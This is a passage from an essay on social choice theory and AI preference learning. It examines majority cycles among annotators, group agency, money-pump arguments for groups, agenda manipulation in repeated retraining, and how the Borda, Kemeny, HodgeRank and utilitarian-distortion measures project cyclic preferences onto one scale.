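The fit's Borda ranking can be useful even under Condorcet's own assumptions. To find the response most likely to be the best, we add up, for each response, the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. When judgments are barely better than chance, this sum is largest for the Borda winner, because the pairs that don't involve a response barely affect its sum. In the uneven cycle, the Borda winner is b. But with 300 annotators, b is more likely than a to be the best only if s is below roughly 0.503, far from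 the 0.6 that the votes suggest.

### Preferences made by a procedure

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think a group can have attitudes of its own, which we cannot always find by looking at its members. Moen (2021) sets out their argument in *Eliminating Group Agency* before attacking it. Three committee members must decide whether a junior academic is a good researcher, whether she is a good teacher, and whether to give her tenure, which requires both. The first member says yes to all three. The second thinks she is a good researcher but a bad teacher, and the third thinks the reverse, so both oppose tenure. Each member's judgments are consistent, but majorities judge her a good researcher and a good teacher and still oppose tenure.

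List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it accepts every consistent combination of opinions, reaches a verdict on every question, weights members equally, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. They recommend giving up the last requirement. The committee could vote only on research and teaching and derive its answer on tenure from the results, which would give the academic tenure. Or it could vote directly on tenure and adjust its other judgments to fit, which would deny her tenure.

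Two committees whose members have identical opinions can therefore reach opposite decisions. In another of Pettit's examples, with three conditions instead of two, the group accepts a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit infer that a group that keeps its judgments consistent, forms mostly true beliefs and acts on them is an agent in its own right. They hold that having a mind depends on how a system functions, not on what it is made of.

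On this account, the annotators in the even cycle have no collective preference yet, but they could form one. Suppose they agreed to compare the two definite verdicts first, and then compare the winner with the balanced answer. Encouragement would beat the firm no but lose to the balanced answer, so the group would have chosen b. As Ingham explains, Thomas Hobbes similarly thought that citizens who meet in an assembly with voting rights have a will, which their majority declares, while the same citizens outside the assembly are a crowd that has none.

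Other procedures would have produced a or c, so the group's preference seems to depend on an arbitrary choice of procedure. List and Pettit can reply that this dependence is what it means for a group to make a preference. That reply is convincing only if the members have some reason to accept the procedure as theirs.

Moen denies that such procedures create a group mind, because members can vote strategically. Suppose the two opponents of tenure care mainly about the outcome. If the committee votes only on research and teaching, the second member will vote against her research and the third against her teaching, and tenure fails, just as it would in a direct vote. If they care mainly about the judgments on research and teaching, they can get those adopted under either procedure, and tenure succeeds. The members' aims explain the decision in both cases, so Moen sees no need for a group agent.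 This assumes that members can predict each other's votes and know how the group will combine them. Annotators can rarely do either, so Moen's argument applies less directly to them than to a committee.

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts that groups can be agents but denies that they are fully rational. Unlike a person, a group can tell us what it intends only through its members, so we can identify its intention only by applying a known rule to their attitudes. Such rules sometimes give contradictory results. People still attribute a decision to the US Supreme Court, for instance, when the judges' published reasons imply majority beliefs that conflict with it.

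Flanagan makes an exception for cycles. He finds it hard to conceive of an intention that prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and thinks we should not attribute any intention to a group whose rule produces this result. On his view, then, the population in the even cycle does not intend anything under majority rule. A group that tries to escape a contradiction by voting on which of its judgments to revise may face the same problem, since that vote can also cycle.

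The mythical user meets some of List and Pettit's conditions better than the annotators do. Its scores always form a consistent order, and the developer trains a system to act on them. But the annotators did not choose the procedure that produces the scores, cannot revise it, and usually don't see its result. If the scores express any group's attitude, it is more plausibly that of the company that designed the procedure than that of the annotators.

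### Matching a preference and treating people fairly

A system can match a population's preference only if the population has one. Treating people fairly does not require the population to have a preference, because fairness concerns how the system's behavior affects each person and how much say each person has.

Matching a population's preference and treating its members fairly are separate aims. If 60 percent of annotators rank abc and the other 40 percent rank cba, a system that follows the majorities gives the same 40 percent their least favorite response every time. It matches the majority preference but arguably treats the minority unfairly. In the even cycle, the population may have no preference to match, but a developer can still ask whether each group counts equally.

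Average utility is a standard that needs no collective preference, and Gölz and colleagues regard it as a minimal requirement for serving diverse users. Suppose every annotator in the even cycle values their favorite response at 1 and their least favorite at 0. The abc and bca groups value their second choice at 0.1, while the cab group values its second choice, a, at 0.9. The average utility of a is then about 0.63, against 0.37 for each of the others. Response a therefore serves people best on average, even though the comparisons favor no response. However, an average may hide serious harm to a few people.

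Mackie proposes two other standards for voting rules: equality, which gives each person's view the same weight, and centrality, which favors outcomes as close as practical to what the most people want. He suggests that anyone would choose both if they did not know which voter they were going to be.

These standards don't remove every conflict. Ingham points out that any rule for choosing an option when majorities cycle must sometimes treat people unequally, choose an option even though everyone prefers another, or switch from option x to option y just after x has gained support against y.

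Hannu Nurmi's example, which Mackie discusses, shows how the last of these can happen. Suppose fifteen annotators form the even cycle, five in each group, and a tie-break selects b. One annotator then switches from abc to bac, and all five in the cab group switch to acb. The number who prefer b to a rises from five to six, but Borda counting now selects a. Mackie thinks this is the right result, because a has also overtaken c in five rankings. Someone who thinks only the comparison between a and b should matter would call it perverse. Both can want to treat all fifteen annotators fairly and still disagree about which rule does so.

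Taking turns is another way to be fair without a collective preference. Buchanan, quoted by Econlib, later suggested that a "guaranteed rotation of outcomes" might be preferable because it lets the losers in one round join the majority in another. He cared more about protecting minorities than about stable results. The political scientist Nicholas Miller similarly argued in 1983 that cycles help democracies survive because losers can hope to win next time. Mackie objects that if cycles let any minority win, they would also let extreme and widely disliked options win. This danger is limited in the even cycle because each of the three responses is one group's favorite and another group's second choice.

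A developer could also ask for consent instead of preference. A summary of Mahendra Prasad's work, *Resolving Majority Rule's Irrationality*, describes majority rule as choosing what most people would accept, for instance by letting them approve as many options as they like. Approval totals cannot cycle, because each option's total is a single number. But a ranking does not show which responses a person finds acceptable, so the developer would have to ask annotators a new question.

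Fairness may also require that people have some control over what a system does. Ingham argues that the power to remove officials is not enough, and imagines a regime where all the candidates come from one social class and share the same unpopular views. Voters there can replace a leader but not change the policy. Users who can switch only between systems trained on similar mythical users have a similarly limited choice. In a direct democracy, by contrast, any majority can block a proposal, and Ingham argues that this gives citizens real control whether or not they have a collective will. Developers could give annotators some of this control by letting them vote on how to combine their judgments, although the majorities in that vote might cycle too.

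## Whether the money-pump argument applies to a group

Many philosophers and economists regard cyclic preferences as irrational in a person. Their best-known argument is the money pump, in which someone with such preferences makes a series of choices and ends up paying for something they could have kept for free. If the argument also held for groups, a population whose majorities cycle would be irrational, and a developer would have a reason to replace the cycle with a single scale.

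### A pump for one person

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic choosing among three contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth giving up $500, but prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

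In the standard pump, the academic starts with A, and a dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A for $20. An academic who considers each offer by itself accepts all three and ends up with A−, which is A with $20 less. This assumes that the academic still prefers A− to B. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin, so they would pay some amount, however small, to swap B for A.

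The academic must also know all the offers in advance, since losing money to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. But an academic who knows the offers can avoid the trap by backward induction, predicting the last choice first and working back. At the third offer, the academic would take A− over B. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A−, while refusing it means keeping C, which the academic prefers. So the academic accepts only the first offer and ends up with C without paying anything.

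Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that catches people who reason backward. In the Upfront Money Pump, the academic again starts with A, but accepting any offer ends the negotiation:

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap A for A− | A− | B, by accepting offer 2 | accept |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | C, by accepting offer 3 | accept |
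| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | accept |

The table is best read from the bottom. The academic would take C at offer 3, and would therefore take B at offer 2 to avoid ending up with C. At offer 1, the real choice is between A− and B, so the academic pays $20 immediately. The academic could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. If the academic would pay one more cent at every step of the cycle, however much they had already spent, a longer version of the pump extracts more than a million dollars.

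One weakness of an earlier pump against people with foresight was its assumption that someone who had just chosen irrationally would still trust themselves to choose rationally afterwards. The Upfront Money Pump does not need this assumption. Suppose it were rational to refuse offer 1. The academic would then reach offer 2 still trusting their own judgment. If it were also rational to refuse offer 2, they would go on to take C at offer 3. But they would then have given up B for C, which is irrational because they prefer B. So they would accept B at offer 2. Since they prefer A− to B, it was not rational to refuse offer 1.

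### Sticking to a plan, and caring about the whole history

The argument assumes decision-tree separability, the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the person can still reach. Defenders of resolute choice reject this premise. They say the academic could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so.

Gustafsson replies by asking how the plan would work at offer 3. If the academic still prefers C to A, following the plan means choosing against their preference. If adopting the plan changed their preferences so that A now comes first, they avoid the pump because their preferences no longer cycle. If the plan makes accepting impossible, the academic has a way of binding themselves that the original problem did not include. Someone could charge for that option, and a high enough charge would restore the pump.

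The replies about changing preferences and binding oneself are strong. The reply about choosing against one's preference is less decisive, because it assumes that only the preference at the moment of choice counts, which a defender of resolute choice denies. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn defended cyclic preferences differently, by letting people choose among lotteries over the options.

Another objection is that the labels A, B and C leave out things people care about. The academic might prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A", and so refuse offer 1. More generally, people can have preferences about whole histories, not just where they end up. For example, someone who buys a round trip on a ferry returns to the same pier with less money but hasn't been cheated.

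If people could distinguish outcomes in any way they liked, no series of choices would be inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. It can be rational to care about enjoying a boat trip but, in his view, not to dislike exploitation for its own sake, because the lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. So the money-pump argument depends on a claim about what people can rationally care about, as well as on logic.

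### A majority in place of the academic

Suppose there are four responses to the user who wants to open a bakery. Response a is the firm no, b is the balanced answer, and x is encouragement. Response y is the same encouragement plus an advertisement for a loan company that everybody finds slightly annoying. Three voters, or three equal groups of annotators, rank the responses from best to worst as xyba, axyb and baxy.

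The three voters start with x and compare it with a, then compare the winner with b, and then compare that winner with y. Each voter votes for the response they prefer of the two. Two of the three prefer a to x, two prefer b to a, and two prefer y to b, so the group moves from x to a, then to b, and then to y, even though all three prefer x to y.

These votes follow the standard pump exactly. Response x plays the part of A, a plays C, b plays B, and y plays A−, with the advertisement as the payment. But the table, which gives each voter's rank for each response, shows an important difference from the academic's case:

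| Voter | x | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xyba | 1st | 4th | 3rd | 2nd |
| axyb | 2nd | 1st | 4th | 3rd |
| baxy | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | 4th |

Each voter gains one place in two of the votes and loses three places in the third, where the other two voters outvote them. The academic agreed to every swap, but each voter here opposes the one change that leaves them worse off. For instance, once the group has moved to a, the xyba voter is right to prefer b, and once it has moved to b, right to prefer y.

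The same thing happens if the group goes from b straight back to x and each supporter of a change pays a dollar for it. Every voter is on the winning side twice, so each pays two dollars and the group ends up back at x. Each voter paid only to undo part of the harm done by the other two.

A full loop could still be worth paying for if the voters care about the whole history. Going from x to a to b and back gives each voter their favorite response for a while, so they might accept the fees in order to take turns. This does not justify ending up with y, since all three could have had x without the advertisement.

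### What farsighted voters would do

Whether foresight protects a group depends on the voting procedure. The votes above follow the amendment procedure, in which each new option faces the winner of the previous vote. Suppose the voters know the order of the votes and one another's rankings. In the last vote, y would beat b but lose to a or x, so choosing b in the second vote means ending up with y. Two of the three voters prefer a to y, and all three prefer x to y, so in the second vote the group would keep whichever of a or x had won the first. The first vote therefore decides whether the group ends up with a or x, and a wins. The group stops at a, just as the academic stopped at C.

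Barberà and Gerber (2017) prove in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* that this protection is general. Under the amendment procedure, farsighted voters who decide by majority always choose an "uncovered" option. An uncovered option beats every other option either directly or in two steps, by beating something that beats the other option. Response y fails this test because it loses to x and beats only b, which does not beat x. Any option that everybody ranks below some other option fails in the same way.

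Under the successive procedure, voters approve or reject one option at a time, and the first approval ends the voting. Suppose they vote on y, then b, then a, and get x if they reject all three. This is the Upfront Money Pump with a majority in place of the academic. In the last vote, a would beat x, so in the vote on b, a majority would approve b to avoid a. The vote on y is therefore a choice between y and b, and two of the three voters prefer y. They approve y, the response with the advertisement, although rejecting everything would have given them the same response without it. Barberà and Gerber use the same rankings, with different letters, to show how the two procedures differ.

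Both procedures are common in parliaments, according to *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025). The amendment procedure offers its protection only if voters look ahead. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) reports an older proof that, if people simply vote for whichever of the two options in front of them they prefer, any option in the top cycle can win under some order of votes. The top cycle is the set of options from which a chain of majority wins leads to every other option, and here it includes y.

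The voters could try to be resolute together by signing an agreement to reject every offer and keep x. Resolute choice is more plausible for a group than for the academic, because a contract can bind people in a way that a private plan cannot. But the possible agreements also cycle, because the axyb and baxy voters would rather agree on a than on x, the xyba and baxy voters would rather agree on b than on a, and the xyba and axyb voters would rather agree on x than on b.

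All three would accept replacing y with x at the start of the successive procedure. The first vote is then between x and b, and x wins. The voting order and who chooses it therefore matter to everyone.

### The power to set the agenda

Suppose the loan company pays the group's chair, who ranks the responses y, b, a, x. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a chair who can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. One of its examples again has the same voters, with different letters. The group starts with x, the chair can make three proposals, and everyone is farsighted.

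The chair proposes a, then b, then y, and all three proposals pass. If the voters rejected a and kept x, the chair would have two proposals left and could propose a again. Accepting it then would lead to b in the last round, and rejecting it would lead to a. A majority prefers b to a, so rejecting the first proposal leads to b. Accepting the first proposal leads to y, which the chair can reach from a by the same method. The first vote is therefore a choice between y and b, and y wins two to one. The voters foresee the whole path and still move from x to y, which they all like less.

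A chair who had to announce a fixed list of proposals could do no better than b. Ali and colleagues show that the flexible chair can always get their favorite option within one round fewer than the number of options, if for every other option there is an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer to it. If this condition fails, some starting points can never lead to the chair's favorite.

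The chair's power also depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when farsighted voters can reconsider forever, the chair is much weaker, because no decision is final.

### How far majorities can lead a group

The best-known result about agenda control is the McKelvey–Schofield theorem, from the 1970s. It concerns options that vary continuously along several dimensions, such as tone, length and caution. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that majority cycles among such options generally extend over the whole space, so that a chain of majority votes connects almost any option to almost any other. The proof requires only that people's preferences vary continuously and that no two people have exactly the same preferences around any point. McKelvey points out that the chain can even end at options everyone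 likes less than some alternative.

The earlier dispute over how much the bakery answer should say about risks, finances and rewards shows how, if the total length can also change. Each of three people cares only about the length of one topic, measured here in lines:

| Vote | Risks | Finances | Rewards | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| 1 | 31 | 31 | 0 | the risks and finances voters |
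| 2 | 32 | 0 | 1 | the risks and rewards voters |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | the finances and rewards voters |

Three people take three majority votes on a 90-line answer. In each vote, one person loses almost everything and the other two gain one line each. After the third vote, only three lines remain, and all three people are much worse off than at the start.

The theorem shows that such chains exist, but not that groups are likely to follow them. The proposals in the table are extreme, and somebody had to choose them carefully. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, argue that majority voting pulls outcomes toward the center of opinion, so a chair can move a group toward the center much more easily than away from it. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space*, cite a more precise result, that most reasonable agendas lead to outcomes within four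 radii of the center of the "yolk". In two dimensions, the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' favorite points in half. A group that agrees on roughly where the center lies is therefore fairly safe unless someone deliberately tries to lead it away.

### Whether an AI system faces a series of trades

If a developer sets an alignment target (whatever a system is trained to match or maximize) only once, no series of trades takes place. The scores of a fitted reward model stay the same, so a system that moves only to higher-scoring responses can never return to where it began. This holds even if the annotators disagree or the scores represent them poorly, because the system follows the scores instead of the votes.

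Producing a single answer can still involve a series of votes. Suppose a system generates responses x, a, b and y and chooses among them by knockout, using a judge trained to predict which of two responses most annotators prefer. If the judge compares x with a, the winner with b, and that winner with y, the system gives the user y. The judge can be right in all three comparisons, but comparing all six pairs would have shown that everybody prefers x to y.

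Repeated retraining is closer to the money pump. Suppose that in each round the developer asks annotators to compare the system's current response with a new candidate, and trains the system to give whichever the majority prefers. If the candidates arrive in the order a, b, y, the system's response changes from x to y in three rounds. The developer could truthfully report that annotators preferred each version to the one before it by two to one.

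Annotators in this process normally see only the current pair and don't know what the next candidate will be. Like voters who consider only the current vote, they lack the protection that foresight gives under the amendment procedure. Retraining has no deadline, but that doesn't help them either, because an open-ended process weakens a chair only when voters anticipate what comes next. The developer, like the chair, can choose each new candidate after seeing the last result.

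If the developer gains from the advertisement in y, the annotators' employer is also the exploiter. A developer with no such motive can still exploit itself by accident, because it pays for labels and computing time in every round, and a cycle can bring the system back to a response it gave before. Dong and colleagues found that retraining need not make cycles rarer, which suggests that more rounds won't necessarily solve the problem.

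Actual retraining changes the answers to many prompts at once, usually moves the system only part of the way toward the preferred response, and may use candidates from several earlier versions. An exact loop is therefore unlikely, but the system could still drift toward something worse, and comparing each version only with the previous one would not reveal it. A developer can guard against this by keeping old versions and including them in new comparisons. In the example, a single comparison of y with x would reveal the loss.

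### Protection that lasts only while the candidates stay the same

A projection seems to offer a simpler solution. It is a rule that turns possibly cyclic win probabilities into one score or ranking. For example, with all four candidates present, Borda counting gives x 6 points, a 5, b 4 and y 3, so the system keeps x and refuses every swap.

The protection disappears if the developer applies the same rule to two candidates at a time. With only two, the Borda winner is whichever response the majority prefers. Applying the rule to each pair in turn therefore takes the system from x to a to b to y, as the votes did.

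The even cycle shows the same problem without a response that everyone dislikes. Its three responses tie when the pool contains them equally, but suppose the system currently gives b and the developer compares it only with a. Response a wins, c beats a in the next round, and b beats c in the round after that. Each Bradley–Terry fit gives the winner a lead of log 2, or about 0.69. A developer who added up these leads to measure progress would count a gain of about 2.08, even though the system was giving b again.

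Other projections have the same limitation. Any rule that follows the majority when choosing between two responses will reproduce the cycle, however it handles larger sets. Kenneth May's theorem implies that a developer can avoid this only by giving up one of the basic conditions for two-option votes, such as treating both responses alike.

Changing the candidates can also change the result without any sequence of votes. If we remove y from the four-response example, the other three tie with 3 points each. Adding y back puts x first, because all three voters prefer x to y, two prefer a to y, and only one prefers b to y. Feld and Grofman show that, in general, you can help one option overtake another by adding options that the first beats by a much larger margin than the second does. They conclude that people should use the Borda count only when the set of options is clearly defined, and the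 possible responses to a prompt rarely form such a set.

A developer can restore the protection by scoring every new response against the same stored set of reference responses. Scores then stay comparable between rounds, so as long as the annotators' preferences don't change, no sequence of higher-scoring responses can form a loop. A response also cannot outscore one that everyone ranks above it. But the ranking now depends on which responses are in the reference set, as it previously depended on which were in the candidate pool. The stored responses may also become outdated as the system improves, and the ranking can change each time the developer replaces them.

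### Exploitable procedures and rational people

The money-pump argument gives a good reason to avoid procedures that take a group from x to y when every member prefers x to y, since they fail each member by that member's own standards. This criticism doesn't assume that the group itself has preferences, so someone who agrees with Buchanan that only individuals have them can accept it.

However, the argument has to change when it is applied to a procedure. Gustafsson holds that if certain preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. It does not matter how unlikely the situation is, because he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. But a developer cares about the effects. A procedure that could produce y only after an absurd series of proposals may be acceptable, especially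 since the pooled preferences of large groups of voters rarely cycle. The danger is greater when someone can choose the candidates one at a time and profits from the result.

The argument does not show that the people behind the cycle are irrational. An exploiter who dealt with them one at a time would fail. The xyba voter, starting with x, would refuse every swap. The axyb voter would swap x for a and then stop, and the baxy voter would accept b and then stop. None of them would end up with y. The argument does apply to annotators whose own preferences form a cycle, but it is often impossible to tell from pooled comparisons alone whether there are any.

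Gustafsson considers the objection that the academic cannot choose to keep A, because they cannot control what they will do at the later offers. He answers that the academic cannot secure A because of their own cyclic preferences, so those preferences are at fault. The voters, by contrast, cannot secure x because a new majority forms at each vote. The academic could escape the pump by revising one preference, perhaps after deciding how much rank is worth in money. The voters could escape in the same way only if at least one of them came to want a different answer, and being outvoted does not give a voter a reason to want one.

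## Which single scale distorts a cyclic population least

A developer who scores every response against the same stored references still has to choose how to project the judgments onto a single scale. Every scale misrepresents a cycle somewhere, and which one misrepresents it least depends on the kind of error being counted. A scale can predict the wrong percentages, overrule individual judgments, or rank first a response that people value less than another. A rule that keeps one of these errors small can make the others large.

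The even cycle is too symmetrical to show the difference. In the uneven cycle, 60 percent of annotators prefer the firm no (a) to the balanced answer (b), 75 percent prefer the balanced answer to encouragement (c), and 55 percent prefer encouragement to the firm no.

### Three rules, three results

If the three responses are equally common in the pool, their Borda scores are 0.550 for b, 0.517 for a and 0.433 for c, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them b, a, c. Response b comes first because its large win over c outweighs its loss to a. The fit predicts that 53 percent prefer b to a, 62 percent prefer b to c, and 58 percent prefer a to c. The true figures are 40, 75 and 45 percent, so every prediction is wrong by about 13 points. The ranking also contradicts two of the three majorities, although some rankings contradict only one.

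Halpern and colleagues say that Borda scoring rewards breadth of acceptability. It favors a compromise that does reasonably well against every other response over one with stronger support in a single contest. They also mention the classic complaint that this helps bland responses beat distinctive ones. In the bakery example, the answer that takes no side wins.

The Kemeny ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest individual judgments, and by the earlier count it is a, b, c. In a three-way cycle it contradicts only the smallest majority, here the 55 percent who prefer c to a.

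Small changes in opinion can greatly change the Kemeny ranking. If support for c over a rose from 55 to 61 percent, the majority for a over b would become the smallest, and the ranking would become b, c, a, with response a falling from first place to last. Under Borda scoring, a would stay in second place until support for c over a passed 67.5 percent.

Near-duplicates can also change the Kemeny ranking. Suppose the pool contains three paraphrases of c that everyone likes equally. The ranking a, b, c now sides with the 45 percent against the 55 percent three times, once for each paraphrase. Each time, it overrules a net ten judgments per 100 annotators, for a total of 30. Overruling the majority for a over b overrules a net 20, so the ranking again becomes b, c, a. The Kemeny ranking also has no scores, so a developer who wants to train on it must decide how far apart to place the responses,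 and the gaps affect how strongly the tuned system favors the winner.

The Copeland ranking ties all three responses, as it did in the even cycle, because each wins one majority contest. It treats the 55 percent majority the same as the 75 percent majority, so it discards the information that distinguishes the uneven cycle from the even one.

Voting rules can pick different winners even when majority preferences don't cycle. Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, gives an example of 114 voters for whom A beats both rivals by majority vote, B has the highest Borda score, and C has the most first places. He also reports that with ten candidates, a single set of ballots can produce more than 84 million rankings, depending on how many points each position earns.

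### Splitting the margins into a ranking and a cycle

Another way to measure the error is to compare a scale's score differences with the majority margins. In the uneven cycle, these are 0.2 for a over b, 0.5 for b over c, and 0.1 for c over a. HodgeRank, a method that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2011, looks for the scores s that minimize

Σ [m(x,y) − (s(x) − s(y))]²,

where m(x,y) is the majority margin of x over y and the sum runs over all pairs. When every pair has equal weight, the best score for a response is its average margin against all the responses, counting a zero for itself. That gives

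s(a) = (0.2 − 0.1)/3 = 0.033,
s(b) = (0.5 − 0.2)/3 = 0.100,
s(c) = (0.1 − 0.5)/3 = −0.133.

The differences between these scores form the ranking part of the margins. Whatever remains is the cyclic part:

| Contest | Majority margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.200 | −0.067 | 0.267 |
| b over c | 0.500 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| c over a | 0.100 | −0.167 | 0.267 |
| Sum of squares | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.213 |

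The remainder is the same in all three contests, so it is an even cycle. The squares of the two parts add up to the total squared margins, 0.300. The cyclic part accounts for 0.213 of that, or 71 percent, and the best possible scale accounts for the other 29 percent. In the even cycle, the cyclic part accounts for 100 percent.

HodgeRank gives the same order as Borda scoring because it uses the same averages. With an equal pool, a response's Borda score is 1/2 plus half its HodgeRank score. The Copeland ranking comes from the same least-squares method if we first round every majority up to unanimity. All three margins then become 1, the least-squares scores are all zero, and only a cycle is left.

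The cyclic part can be 71 percent even if no annotator's own preferences cycle. It can also be large without a Condorcet cycle. In the earlier population, 51 percent rank abc, 48 percent bca and 1 percent cba. Response a wins both its contests, yet the cyclic part accounts for 33 percent of the squared margins. Once that part is removed, b scores far higher than a. Removing the cyclic part can therefore overturn a Condorcet winner, and anyone who recommends doing so needs an argument that it carries no information about what the group wants.

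### Whether the cyclic part should cancel

Saari offers such an argument by splitting up the rankings that people hold instead of the margins. Three options have six possible rankings, so six numbers describe any population, and he divides them into four independent parts. One part has equal numbers of people with every ranking and produces only ties. In the Basic part, majority votes and all the rules that award points by position agree. The Reversal part makes the point-based rules disagree but doesn't affect majority votes. The Condorcet part affects only majority votes, and consists of equal numbers of abc, bca and cab, with the opposite three rankings counted negatively.

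Saari thinks the Condorcet part should cancel. If one person ranks abc, another bca and another cab, each option comes first once, second once and third once. None has an advantage, so the three people should have no effect on the result. Among the rules that award points by position, only the Borda count is unaffected by both this part and the Reversal part.

Suppose 100 annotators produce the uneven cycle, with 35 ranking abc, 30 bca, 25 cab and 10 bac. We can remove 25 balanced trios, each with one abc, one bca and one cab. The remaining 25 annotators prefer b to a by 15 to 10, b to c by 25 to 0, and a to c by 20 to 5. These majorities no longer form a cycle, and they match the Borda ranking b, a, c.

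The result is less tidy if the same win probabilities come from 45 people with the ranking abc, 30 with bca, 15 with cab and 10 with cba. Removing 15 balanced trios and 10 pairs with opposite rankings leaves 20 abc and 15 bca people. No trio is left to remove, and a majority still prefers a to b, yet Saari's method finds a cyclic part in this remainder and puts b first. This is because, if removing a balanced trio never matters, adding one never matters either. Adding 15 trios with the rankings cba, acb and bac, and then removing opposite pairs, leaves 15 people who rank bac and 5 who rank abc, so b beats a. It is easy to accept removing balanced trios, but harder to see why adding 45 hypothetical people should decide the result for the 35 real people who remained.

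Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, disputes the step that calls the trio balanced. Each option appears once in each position, but opinions about pairs are not balanced, since two of the three members prefer a to b. Removing 25 trios in the first example takes away 50 votes for a over b and only 25 for b over a, which turns a majority of 60 to 40 into a minority of 10 to 15. Someone who thinks that a group decision should reflect judgments about pairs will not regard this as neutral. Removing two people with opposite rankings instead takes one vote from each side of every contest and leaves both the Kemeny and Borda rankings unchanged.

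Saari also argues that pairwise votes ignore that voters have rankings. Suppose three voters produce a two-to-one majority for a over b, for b over c and for c over a. Five combinations of answers give this result, if we ignore which voter gave which answers. Only one consists of three voters with rankings. In three others, two voters hold opposite rankings and the third has circular preferences. In the last, two voters have the same circular preferences and the third has the reverse. A circular group preference would be a natural outcome in the four cases that include circular voters, and Saari says that majority voting treats the three voters as if they were one of those four cases.

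Risse grants that this counts against taking majority votes on each pair, but he defends the Kemeny ranking. He says that if voters might have circular preferences, we can ask them for rankings. He adds that Borda counting needs rankings anyway, so its supporters cannot object to how a rival method handles people without them. Saari replies in *Which is better* (2006) that a Borda score is also the sum of an option's pairwise votes, so Borda counting works even for people with circular preferences, whose circular votes cancel to a tie.

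Saari's point is correct, and it matters more for reward models than for elections. Pooled comparisons contain no rankings, but a Bradley–Terry fit still computes Borda scores from them. The developer often can't tell which of the five combinations produced a cycle. But that doesn't make a tie the correct description of the trio.

Risse thinks both methods are reasonable and does not claim that the Kemeny ranking is better. Kemeny's method finds the whole ranking with the most support from judgments about pairs, while Borda's measures how much support each option has. Saari objects that one extra voter among 17,001 can move an option from the top of the Kemeny ranking to the bottom. Risse replies that a supporter of majority decisions already accepts that one vote can decide an election.

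This seems to be the best reading of the dispute, but it doesn't justify picking either rule at random, because the purpose of the scale can favor one. If annotators objected strongly to losing a particular head-to-head contest, the Kemeny ranking would preserve more of their judgments. If the scores are meant to show how a response does against typical alternatives, Borda fits better, provided the pool is typical. Risse quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who defends Borda on the grounds that the number of options a voter places between two others roughly indicates how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. With machine-generated responses, that number may instead reflect how often the generator repeats itself.

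### Losing as little average utility as possible

None of these measures accounts for how much people benefit. Suppose that in the earlier population of 35 abc, 30 bca, 25 cab and 10 bac, everyone values their favorite response at 1 and their least favorite at 0. The bca group values its second choice, c, at 0.9, and everyone else values their second choice at 0.1. Average utility is then 0.52 for c, 0.435 for b and 0.385 for a. Both Borda and Kemeny rank c last, even though it has the highest average utility, about 1.2 times that of b and 1.35 times that of a.

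A rule's utilitarian distortion is the highest average utility the system could achieve divided by the average utility the rule delivers, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and larger numbers are worse.

Older research on distortion assumed that people always choose what they prefer. Comparisons then show nothing about how much people care, and the measure gives strange advice. Borda's distortion is infinite, and among rules that always name a single winner, the best is to count first places, which few voting theorists recommend. Gölz and colleagues get more useful results by assuming that people make mistakes. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the user picks x over y with probability

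σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))).

κ is the same for every user and sets how reliably they choose the response they value more. If a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1 percent of the time, κ is about 4.6. Users may have different utilities, so the pooled win probabilities can still cycle. The results below also assume unlimited comparisons, with the two responses in each pair drawn independently from the pool unless stated otherwise.

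Mistakes help show how strong a preference is because they are more common when it is weak. A user who barely prefers x picks it only slightly more than half the time, while one who strongly prefers it almost always does. If choice probabilities rose linearly with the difference in utility, averaging them over users would reveal which response had the highest average utility. But the curve σ flattens out, so doubling a large difference hardly changes the choice probability, and strong preferences count for less than they should.

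Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is therefore unavoidable. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

when there are many responses. At κ = 4.6, D is about 2.34, so a method may deliver only 43 percent of the achievable average. For large κ, D is roughly κ/2. More reliable annotators make the guarantee worse, because their choices say less about how much they care.

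The proof uses a population in which, at κ = 4.6, 2.3 percent of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 97.7 percent value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every contest then splits almost exactly evenly, because a few strong preferences balance many weak ones. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but the comparisons don't reveal which one it is. With several comparisons per user, a method might find it by looking for patterns within each person's answers. But the bound still applies to any rule that gives no more than an even share of probability to a response that loses every majority contest. Both Borda scoring and Nash learning, which trains a system to win at least half of its pairwise comparisons against any alternative, meet this condition.

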